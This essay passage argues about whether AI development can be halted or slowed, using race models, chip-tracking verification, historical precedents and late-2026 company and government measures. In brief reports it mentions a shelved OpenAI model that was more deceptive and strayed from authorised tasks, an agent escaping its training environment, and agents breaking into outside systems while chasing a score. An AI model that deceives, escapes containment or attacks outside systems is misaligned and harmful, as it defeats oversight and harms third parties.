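But Fudenberg and Koh's model has only two companies, and both assess the danger correctly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If each of 72 programmes independently had a 95% chance of holding back, the chance that all would hold back would be about 2.5%. Having more competitors may also make each company hurry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which dividing the same resources among more companies shifts those resources towards speed.

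Companies that fall behind may be especially likely to act unsafely. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a simplified race chose the unsafe option more often when they were losing. They also responded to their opponent's last move, so one player's recklessness could spread to the other. A laboratory game is very different from corporate decision-making, but the result suggests that an agreement which leaves one side permanently behind would be fragile.

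Most of the 72 programmes had no prospect of training a leading model, however reckless they were, because they could not obtain enough chips.

### Whether anyone could verify a limit

An agreement to stop or slow AI development would need some way to catch cheats. Tracking chips could provide one, because a few companies make almost everything needed for the most advanced AI chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that goes with them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors who watched these companies could follow each new chip from the factory to its data centre.

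Koopmanschap and Barten work for the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit concerned with extinction risk. They divide enforcement into three tasks: making sure known chips are used within the rules, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. They think the first two are technically feasible. Inspectors could install cameras, measure how much power the chips draw, and rerun declared training jobs to check whether the results match. As a last resort, they could shut a data centre down. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) takes this approach. It would let people keep using existing services such as ChatGPT but require them to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify.

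Hidden chips are much harder to deal with. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Much of the rest is probably traceable too, but about a million chips could still be unaccounted for. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre with the power of about 10,000 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, because it needs cooling equipment that looks odd on a building of its size. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container. But nobody can rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if its owners are trying to hide it.

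A hidden site matters more when the limit on training is low. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above a fixed number of calculations, with limits ranging from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup>. If an H100 chip does 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful calculations a second, 10,000 of them would break the strictest limit in about three days and a limit of 10<sup>25</sup> in about a month, but would need almost eight years to break the loosest. So governments could probably enforce a ban on the largest training runs, but would struggle to enforce one on runs that a secret site could finish in a month.

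Verification can be useful without being perfect. In the two-player game, a developer needs only 37.5% confidence that its rival is holding back before it does the same. But that figure assumes that losing the race is merely disappointing. If a government feared conquest and gave being overtaken a value of −10 instead of 1, it would need about 92% confidence. Present methods might therefore give two companies enough confidence to hold back, but fall well short of what two hostile armies would need.

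Koopmanschap and Barten considered only whether enforcement is technically possible. They did not examine how the United States and China would check each other's inspections, or what anyone would do after discovering a violation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) raises a related doubt about shared export controls, which seem hard to protect against a member that later decides to break the agreement, because it could buy all the chips it needs before leaving.

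### Cheaper training and open-weight models

Chip controls will also become less effective over time. Better algorithms reduce the number of calculations needed to train a dangerous model, and better chips do the same work in less space. New methods may let developers spread training across many distant sites or use ordinary consumer chips, which would not be tracked under most proposals.

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the pessimistic case in a 2022 passage that Grace quotes. He wrote that people cannot simply decide not to build AGI, because "GPUs are everywhere", meaning the graphics chips that AI runs on. He expected that two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five others could too. If the powerful developers all held back, he argued, that would only delay the deadline.

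Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 100,000 H100s today, and that the number halves every year. Satellites could probably detect a data centre with the 12,500 needed after three years, but probably not one with the 6,250 needed after four. Controlling chips would therefore work for a little over three years in this example. Governments could try to extend that period by restricting research on efficiency, but research ideas are much easier to hide than data centres.

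Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a problem even sooner. Axios reports that Chinese open-weight models are catching up with American ones and putting advanced capabilities beyond the control of any one company or government. Someone who downloads one can skip the most expensive part of training and pay only for improvements. The draft treaty therefore sets a separate limit of 10<sup>23</sup> calculations on further training. Under the same assumption as before, the hundred chips in a container would reach that limit in about a month, undetected by satellites.

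Open-weight models get their abilities from training on large numbers of chips. If governments stopped the largest training runs, they would also stop the release of stronger open models, though they could not recall the ones already in circulation. This would work only if China took part. American officials often cite China as the reason they cannot slow down, but Grace points out that if the United States would agree to slow down were it not for China, then China is in an excellent position to propose that both do so.

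### Halting, slowing and steering

People can slow AI development without halting it. They can also steer it by changing which systems developers build and what precautions they take. A company that would lose its investors if it stopped for a year might survive a month's delay, and a government that would never give up AI might still agree not to let AI systems design their own successors unsupervised.

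Amodei's plan of September 2026 does not include a halt. After the embedded evaluators, he wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. This would need government help because some such agreements are legally difficult. He then wants democratic governments to seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Fortune (2026) reports the same reasoning from experts, who say that no company can credibly slow down alone and that the companies therefore want rules that bind all of them. Companies may be able to stop together even though none can stop alone.

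Some critics think that slowing down is not enough. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. He first compared Amodei's plan to slowing to 50, when the driver needs to stop. Anthropic then promised not to use each new leading model for research on making AI more capable until 14 days after training it. Häggström now thinks 85 would be a fairer figure. Even over six generations of models, the delays would add up to only 84 days.

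Häggström is right that 84 days is very little time to solve a problem that has occupied researchers for more than a decade. But he is objecting to the length of the delay, and a longer one could help considerably. In the earlier lead-time example, delaying AGI by two years would lower the chance that it arrives before the safeguards from 17.5% to 14.5%, even if work on them began immediately. Grace adds that politics and public opinion can change a great deal in a couple of years, so a short delay may also make a longer one possible.

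Better safeguards would help even if nobody slowed down. In the earlier example, two developers are both racing, and a catastrophe subtracts 20 from each developer's payoff. If better safeguards cut the probability of catastrophe from 0.12 to 0.06, each developer's expected payoff rises from −0.4 to 0.8. Grace gives an example in which one side should put everything into safety even though its opponent is racing. She assumes that half of its safety work also benefits the opponent, and that making the likely winner safer is worth more than a chance of winning. She does not think highly of her own models, but they show that a developer has options other than racing or standing still.

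Safeguards can make developers more likely to race. If they also halve the danger from a lone racer, racing alone has a payoff of 3, the same as mutual restraint. Any further improvement would bring back the prisoner's dilemma, and two developers who had been holding back might start to race because racing had become safer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, because companies can then advance faster without running into danger.

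Amodei writes that the size of the risk from AI depends on how people build and govern it, though people sometimes imagine it as a roll of dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Karpf, who trusts Amodei's company much less, agrees that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, since regulation rewards some uses of a technology and punishes others. Even if nobody can halt AI, an objector would still have to prove both of them wrong about this to show that concern is pointless.

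## Past technologies that were restrained, and attempts to slow AI since 2023

The inevitability objection is partly a prediction about how people behave, and there is some historical evidence on that, since people have held back several technologies that somebody wanted. How well these cases apply to AI depends on why each restraint held and what happened when somebody broke it.

### Recombinant DNA

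In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another. Some worried that a laboratory might put genes from a tumour virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and that the bacterium might escape. In July 1974 Paul Berg, who had planned and then postponed an experiment of this kind, and ten colleagues published a letter asking biologists everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, until people understood the dangers better.

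About 140 people met the following February at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and replaced the moratorium with rules that required stricter precautions for riskier experiments. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the American research, turned these rules into guidelines that its grant-holders had to follow. It relaxed the guidelines within a few years, as the feared accidents did not happen.

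Nobody is known to have broken the moratorium, but it lasted only about seven months and covered a few experiments that few laboratories could do. Compliance became harder once researchers were competing for a valuable result. In 1977 a group at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the insulin gene, used a DNA carrier that the National Institutes of Health had not yet certified. The researchers destroyed the result and repeated the work with an approved carrier.

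The biologists of 1974 also had a plan for their pause, with a short list of experiments and a meeting to decide on precautions. Amodei thinks something like this was missing from the 2023 proposal to pause AI.

### Cloned people and edited embryos

Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in February 1997. Dozens of countries have since banned the cloning of people. The United States has no federal ban, yet nobody there or elsewhere has produced good evidence of a cloned human. Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, so primate biology is not an absolute obstacle. But few people want a clone, many cloned animals die young, and a doctor who tried to clone a person would risk prison or professional ruin. It is hard to say how much of the restraint comes from the law and how much from lack of interest.

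More people might want to edit an embryo's genes, since this could spare a child and its descendants an inherited disease. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit said that it would be irresponsible to go ahead before the method was safe and society broadly agreed. Three years later He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. A third edited child followed, and a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison.

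The norm against heritable embryo editing survived He Jiankui's breach. Other scientists condemned him and did not copy him, though by 2025 some American start-ups were raising money to develop the technology. Such a norm can survive a breach because a single offender does limited damage, in this case to three children and their descendants. People who fear superintelligence think one developer could endanger everybody, so they would consider a norm broken even once to have failed.

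### Biological and nuclear weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three depositary governments, nevertheless built up a secret programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that appeared to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992.

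The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and a plant that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons. This makes it a strong example for people who think that rivals will cheat on any AI agreement. But the United States, which had closed its own programme in 1969, did not reopen it, and most countries never built such weapons. The convention probably helped, but germ weapons are also hard to aim and can infect the side that uses them, so many armies had little reason to want them.

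Nuclear weapons have been limited even though armies wanted them. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. As of 2026, nine do. The world's stockpile fell from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000. These limits came after the weapons existed, and they aren't permanent. The last treaty that capped American and Russian long-range warheads expired in February 2026.

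Nuclear testing shows that countries can keep to a limit and still achieve less than people hoped. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where other countries could easily detect an explosion. All three kept the agreement, and fallout declined, which did a great deal for public health. But they went on testing underground, and the treaty did little to slow the development of weapons. Of the roughly 2,000 nuclear tests to date, about three quarters took place underground, most of them after the treaty.

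### Chemicals that destroy ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that companies once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers disputed this for years. In 1987, two years after British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica, governments signed the Montreal Protocol. Every country eventually joined, and the world has phased out about 99% of the chemicals that the protocol controls.

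The Montreal Protocol is the best precedent for restraining something that companies sell. It set limits that grew stricter over time, restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and paid poorer countries to comply. Researchers could check the result by sampling the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned gas were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell.

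Most companies could accept the Montreal Protocol without being ruined. DuPont, the largest producer, earned only a few per cent of its revenue from CFCs and was well placed to sell the replacements. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, earn their revenue from the technology they would be restraining.

### How AI compares

| Technology | Commercial value | How visible a breach is | Who could do it | Substitutes |
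|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Small then, very large later | Low, though scientists wanted to publish | A small number of laboratories | Safer versions of the experiments |
| Cloned people and edited embryos | Small so far | Low until somebody announces a birth | Many skilled clinics | Ordinary fertility treatment and embryo screening |
| Biological weapons | None | Very low | Most states with a drug industry | Other weapons |
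| Nuclear weapons | Little, but great military value | High for tests, lower for stockpiles | A few states | Underground tests, later computer simulation |
| CFCs | Large, but a small part of the makers' business | High, through air samples | A limited number of chemical firms | Other gases |
| Advanced AI | Enormous | High for the largest training runs, low for research and small runs | A handful of leading companies, many more behind them | Existing or specialised models, for some purposes |

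AI has more commercial value than any of the other technologies, which makes it harder to restrain. The number of actors seems to be less of an obstacle than is commonly thought, since only a few companies can train a leading model and nearly all of them depend on the same chip makers. Whether existing models are an adequate substitute for superintelligence is a matter of judgement. A hospital that wants help with paperwork can keep using the models of 2026 and would lose little if nobody built a superintelligence, but a company hoping a superintelligence will discover its next fifty drugs would have no substitute.

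These cases refute the claim that people always build whatever they can, but none of them combines AI's features, so they don't show that people can halt AI. Governments restrained CFCs after decades of sales, when replacements were in sight. They limited nuclear weapons without abolishing them. Human cloning is the clearest example of people stopping a technology before anyone had begun using it, but hardly anyone was trying to. An objector can fairly point out that people have most easily given up the technologies they wanted least.

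Still, in the nuclear and CFC cases, hostile or competing parties kept to partial limits for decades, and most of the limits proposed for AI are also partial.

### The letter of 2023 and the statement of 2025

The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to include every key developer and be verifiable by outsiders, and the letter asked governments to impose one if the companies did not act quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols. Over 30,000 people eventually signed the letter.

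The letter did not commit anyone to a pause, since few of the signatories ran a company that could have paused. No leading company paused. In April Sam Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he presented this as the existing plan and criticised the letter. In May Google announced that it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4. Nobody released a model clearly stronger than GPT-4 within the six months, so releases alone might have suggested that the pause had happened.

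Suppose the pause had happened and delayed all later progress by six months. At the current doubling time of 3.6 months, that is 1.67 doublings, so AI's time horizon in November 2026 would have been about 8.5 hours instead of 27. This probably overstates the effect. Chip factories would have kept running during the pause and researchers would have kept thinking, so the companies might have made up some of the lost time afterwards.

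Politicians did take up some of the letter's other requests. The letter had asked for oversight of large amounts of computing power, and in October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to the government. President Trump later revoked the order. The letter may have contributed to Biden's order, though officials had plenty of other reasons to act after ChatGPT.

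In October 2025 the same institute published a statement that called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The prohibition had no end date and was to last until there was broad scientific consensus that people could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. The 2023 letter had given a length of time but no such conditions.

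By December 2026 no government had adopted such a ban. In September the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill for one, as did Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in the United States. Opponents say a ban would be hard to enforce because nobody can say exactly where advanced AGI ends and superintelligence begins. The biologists of 1974 had an easier task because they could name the experiments they wanted to pause.

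### What Anthropic promised and did

Amodei's plan of September 2026 asks for much less than either document. He writes that pacing means giving companies enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it, not halting model training or technical progress. The first of his three steps, embedded evaluators, was the only one Anthropic could take by itself, and it committed to that step at once. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

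Karpf had already quoted the writer SE Gyges's complaint that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. The October arrangement does not solve that problem, but an evaluator that can publish can tell the public if its access ends.

In his November sequel, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that people could not build it safely. His second and third reasons would apply even if a halt were easy to arrange, so he is only partly making the inevitability objection.

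Anthropic delayed pretraining (the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text) for its next model by at least six weeks, the first such delay with a stated length. It did so mainly to secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment work. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). According to Michael Parekh's newsletter article on Amodei's "Pacing 2.0", the start of pretraining moved from November to January.

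Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new leading model for research on more capable ones is a promise about future models. Parekh, citing Reuters, notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The most that a wait could achieve is easy to work out. If a company would otherwise produce a leading model every *c* days, and a wait of *w* days delays each one by its full length, then the company produces models more slowly by the share

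*w* / (*c* + *w*).

With a new model every 120 days, a 14-day wait slows the company by at most 10%, a 60-day wait by at most 33%, and a 90-day wait by at most 43%. The true figures would be lower because staff can keep using the previous model during the wait. So the version Anthropic adopted can hardly matter much, but the version Amodei wants in law might.

Amodei also wrote that a federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further, and that it should not weaken companies' liability for harm. This is a better position than the one in the draft bill that leaked in October. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with him on both points but finds Anthropic's overall standard of safety badly inadequate.

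### What OpenAI held back

OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. Reuters reported on September 28, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had dropped the release. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

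This is the clearest case of a leading company declining to sell something it had already built. It also shows that withholding one product does little to slow an industry. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so its customers waited between two and six weeks longer for a new flagship than they would have otherwise. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in the meantime.

OpenAI also says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped its closed training environment. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A pause in training goes further than a cancelled release, because it delays whatever the company would have built next. Outsiders have only OpenAI's word that the pause hurt its competitive position.

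OpenAI was also slow to become cautious. On September 29 the *New York Times* reported that its executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began to break into outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

### The White House accord

That same day, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which includes xAI. The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". Basu reports that Amodei signed but called it only "a start", while David Sacks said the companies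 were "accepting responsibility".

The accord set no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some in early December. By December 31 each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. Each will also aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

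The accord remains voluntary and sets no date by which the auditors must finish their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). A company could meet every deadline without delaying the training of any model. The accord could still support a slowdown, because auditors who know what a company is training could check whether it is obeying a limit, if anybody sets one.

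### Proposals for a limit

On November 30 Altman and Brockman proposed the idea of such a limit, writing that AI laboratories should agree on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limit could rise as safety methods improve and as people become more capable, but a company could pass each threshold only after showing that its safeguards were good enough. They also wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future.

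OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents keeping people in control as a reason both to continue building AI and to limit it. Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. The education researcher Stephen Downes (2026), in a comment with the same title, called the post a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

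The proposal does include a measure, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward the week before. *Perplexity* describes how well a model predicts text after pretraining. If the model gave probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>*N*</sub> to the *N* words that actually came next, its perplexity is

(*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>*N*</sub>)<sup>−1/*N*</sup>.

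Suppose that a model gave the next four words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. These multiply to 1/1,024, and the fourth root of 1,024 is about 5.7. Roughly speaking, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 5.7 equally likely words each time. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a figure that no company's model may go below. (Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss.)

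A limit on perplexity improves on earlier proposals to limit training calculations because it accounts for better training methods. A company that learns to train the same model with half the calculations could comply with a limit on calculations while still breaking a limit on perplexity.

Its main weakness is that it leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining, including the reinforcement learning behind much recent progress. Mowshowitz points out in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that, by OpenAI's own figures, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had much the same perplexity, though they came out almost three years apart. If companies had agreed in 2023 never to go far below GPT-4's perplexity, they could still have made nearly all the progress that OpenAI made up to late 2025. The 1963 nuclear test ban had the same kind of gap, since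 it covered tests in the atmosphere but left governments free to test underground.

Pretraining has improved quickly since then, starting with GPT-5.3, so a limit adopted now would hold back more than one adopted in 2023. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared open-weight models with the same perplexity to estimate how fast models improve when perplexity stays fixed. Their scores on Epoch AI's general index of capability rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. A cap on perplexity might therefore halve the speed of progress at most. If the same ratio applied to METR's time horizon, the doubling time would lengthen from 3.6 months to about 7, the pace from 2019 to 2025. Ivanov doubts that the result applies to the leading companies, which would put more effort into later stages of training if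 a cap limited pretraining.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool, but objected that a limit based on it would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push companies towards more reinforcement learning. More reinforcement learning could itself be harmful, because a model trained to raise its score may try to do so in ways nobody wanted, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face.

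Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies, because they split text into different units and train on different data. OpenAI also used only a small amount of text for its measurements. Toby Ord suspects that the way OpenAI measured partly explains the shape of its graph, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

Nobody had agreed to a limit by early December. But both companies had given their rivals a clearer view of their progress, which they normally guard, and Anthropic did so within days of Mowshowitz's public call for it. This is a small example of the exchanges that arms control depends on, since the United States and the Soviet Union had to agree on how to count missiles before they could limit them.

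### China and American chip rules

A limit that only American companies followed would leave out China, the country that critics of such limits mention most. Chinese officials say more about the danger of AI than these critics usually assume. China's planning agency said in November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to the Chinese news site ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. An essay that month in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, warned that leading models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese publication, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence*.

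Neither the agency's plan nor the essay promises to slow Chinese companies down, but the United States and China have agreed on narrower matters. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in June 1963, a few weeks before they signed the test ban. A hotline doesn't restrain either government, but it gives them practice in telling each other about accidents.

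The United States has also tried to slow China without its consent. Since October 2022 it has restricted the sale of the most advanced AI chips to Chinese buyers, though not consistently. In December 2025, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell them its powerful H200 chip. Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*.

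These rules have had some effect. Brookings, an American think tank, says Chinese laboratories are short of computing power and have to make up for it with better algorithms and engineering. *The Business Times* reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that Moonshot, a leading Chinese laboratory, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign chips. The forecast comes from unnamed sources, but it suggests a much longer delay than any American company has accepted for itself.

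Chip rules are therefore evidence that governments can slow AI developers, at least those that depend on another country's hardware, but their effect on the danger is less clear. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and that export controls help to preserve their lead. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei also thinks that the American lead is big enough for companies to take reasonable precautions, and he supports three further bills on chips. The controls make caution easier, but they improve safety only if the companies use their lead to take precautions rather than to get further ahead. The controls may also encourage Chinese laboratories to find efficient methods that later make hidden training easier, and they give Beijing a reason to suspect that any American proposal to slow down is another way to keep China behind.

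### Whether AI development has slowed

No published measurement shows that AI progress has slowed. METR tracks AI's time horizon, the length of tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take people. Despite three and a half years of calls for restraint, that horizon was growing roughly twice as fast in November 2026 as it had from 2019 to 2025.

That result is damning for the letter of 2023, but it came too early to judge the measures of late 2026.

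| Measure | Whose work it delayed | Length of delay | When a slowdown could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | Nobody's, as far as outsiders can tell | None | It would have shown by 2024 |
| OpenAI's shelved model | OpenAI's customers | About two to six weeks | Autumn 2026 |
| OpenAI's pause in training and testing | OpenAI's | Unknown | Late 2026 or 2027 |
| Anthropic's delay in pretraining | Anthropic's | At least six weeks | When the delayed model appears in 2027 |
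| Anthropic's waiting period | Anthropic's, from its next leading model | At most 14 days per model | 2027, if at all |
| White House accord | Nobody's | None | Only if it leads to limits |
| Chip rule of November 2026 | Chinese companies' | At least about six months per major release at Moonshot if it loses foreign chips entirely, according to unnamed sources | 2027 |

A six-week delay is about 38% of the current doubling time, too little to detect in measurements as uncertain as METR's. Companies could also slow down and still appear to speed up, if AI would otherwise have accelerated its own development even more.

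Restraint on AI succeeds if the leading developers put off something they could build, outsiders can confirm this, and no competitor builds it in the meantime. The delay should also last long enough for somebody to finish a safeguard. By this standard, OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra was a partial success. The company held back a model for a stated reason and later released a different one, but outsiders did not verify the reason and the rest of the industry carried on.

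Attempts to slow AI could fail in an orderly way. Every company might hire its auditor on time and publish its standards while its models improved as fast as before. Companies might also agree on a limit and then raise it whenever a new model was about to cross it. Or one company might keep to the limit and fall behind a competitor that did not, which would discourage others from trying again.

If METR's doubling time returned to seven months in 2027, that would be the first sign of a slowdown, but restraint would not necessarily be the cause. A chip shortage would produce the same curve, and so would present methods ceasing to yield progress, as Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus have predicted. To identify the cause, outsiders would need to know which models the companies could have trained but chose not to, and at present only the embedded evaluators can find that out.
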